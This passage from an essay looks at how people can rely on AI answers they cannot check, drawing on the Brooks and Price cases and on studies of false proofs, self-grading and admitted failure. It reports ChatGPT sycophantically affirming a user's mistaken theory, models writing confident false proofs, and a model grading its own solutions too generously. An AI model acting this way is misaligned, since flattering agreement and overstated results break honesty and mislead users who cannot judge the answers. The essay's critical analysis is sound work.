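Asking a second model is the easiest remedy, and it eventually worked for Brooks, but he had asked Gemini earlier and got the wrong impression, so the wording of the question matters. In the *BrokenMath* tests, telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check whether the statement was correct before trying to prove it cut its rate of false proofs from 70% to about 36%. Asking for "a proof or a disproof", as Price did, takes no extra effort and probably helps in the same way.

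The choice of checker also matters, and a user who can't judge proofs can't tell which checker to believe. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, three models graded Claude Opus 4.6's solutions to the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. GPT-5.4 gave them 47.0%, the same as the final score after human review, while Claude itself gave them 58.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave them 66.1%. The human reviewers could see the models' proposed grades, which may have inflated the agreement between GPT-5.4's grade and the final score.

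Lean avoids this problem when someone trustworthy has already written the statement, but the model still has to produce the proof in Lean. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 did so for only 17% of 41 research-level theorems, though OpenAI's October release suggests that models have improved a lot since. Lean would have helped Brooks much less, because his theory made no precise claim. If ChatGPT had written one for him, he couldn't have told whether it meant what he thought it did.

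Another remedy is for models to admit when they can't solve a problem. They used to do this very rarely. Models admitted it in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), and OpenAI's o3 accounted for all but five of those. Asking a model how confident it is doesn't reliably help either. Petrov and colleagues collected 16 answers to each problem from two models, and picking the answer with the highest or lowest stated confidence made little difference. More recent systems can do better. Anthropic's harness Siege left half of First Proof's October questions blank.

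The most dependable remedy is an expert willing to check the answer. Price had access to this help because Barreto could find mathematicians to check his results. Brooks wrote to many experts and got one reply. The others' silence was reasonable, because amateurs' messages claiming a breakthrough from ChatGPT are nearly always wrong, and experts can't tell from the messages which ones are worth reading.

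Brooks could have made their decision easier by taking a simple test. Although encryption is hard to break, someone who has broken a code can easily prove it by reading out a secret message that another person encrypted. The cryptographer who sent him puzzles was proposing this kind of test. A user who can't judge an argument can often ask the model for a similar result that somebody else can check in minutes.

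### Relying on answers we can't check

A user can gain from an answer they can't check, as most patients gain from their doctors. Hardly anyone can check a diagnosis or the calculations for a bridge, yet we rely on both every day.

This reliance is reasonable because we have evidence about the doctor and the engineer, even though we can't follow their reasoning. Thousands of similar bridges have stood for decades, and we would hear about it if they started to collapse. A second engineer has usually reviewed the design, and the first could lose her licence if the bridge failed.

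AI tools can earn some of the same trust. Over about a year, engineers at the company Aisle used AI to find 35 vulnerabilities that the curl project confirmed and published, more than any other group or individual, according to Stenberg's *A curl audit by Aisle* (2026). If Aisle reports a 36th, the maintainers have good reason to take it seriously before they have checked it. But Aisle's record reflects the work of skilled people as well as the AI, so it doesn't give maintainers the same reason to trust a stranger using the same model.

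A track record also applies only to the kind of task that produced it. GPT-5.5's score of 98% is a good reason to accept its answer to an olympiad problem. But the model resolved none of the 68 open conjectures in *FrontierMath Erdős*, so that score is a poor reason to accept its proof of one.

The user also needs a model that would disagree if the user were wrong, and ChatGPT failed this condition with Brooks. Similarly, a diagnosis is informative only because the doctor would have said something else if the patient had been well. A doctor who confirmed 62% of healthy patients' fears would be nearly useless, however good she was at treating the sick. When a model agrees with almost anything the user proposes, its agreement carries very little information, and asking it 50 more times doesn't add much.

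So a user who cannot judge an answer can still gain from it. An unchecked answer can be well worth having if its source has a good record on similar questions. Even an unreliable answer may be valuable if someone will check it before anyone acts on it. Price's proof began as such an answer, and he could rely on it once the experts and Lean had accepted it, although he understood it no better than when the model wrote it. With neither a good record nor a checker, the user may end up worse off than before, as Brooks did.
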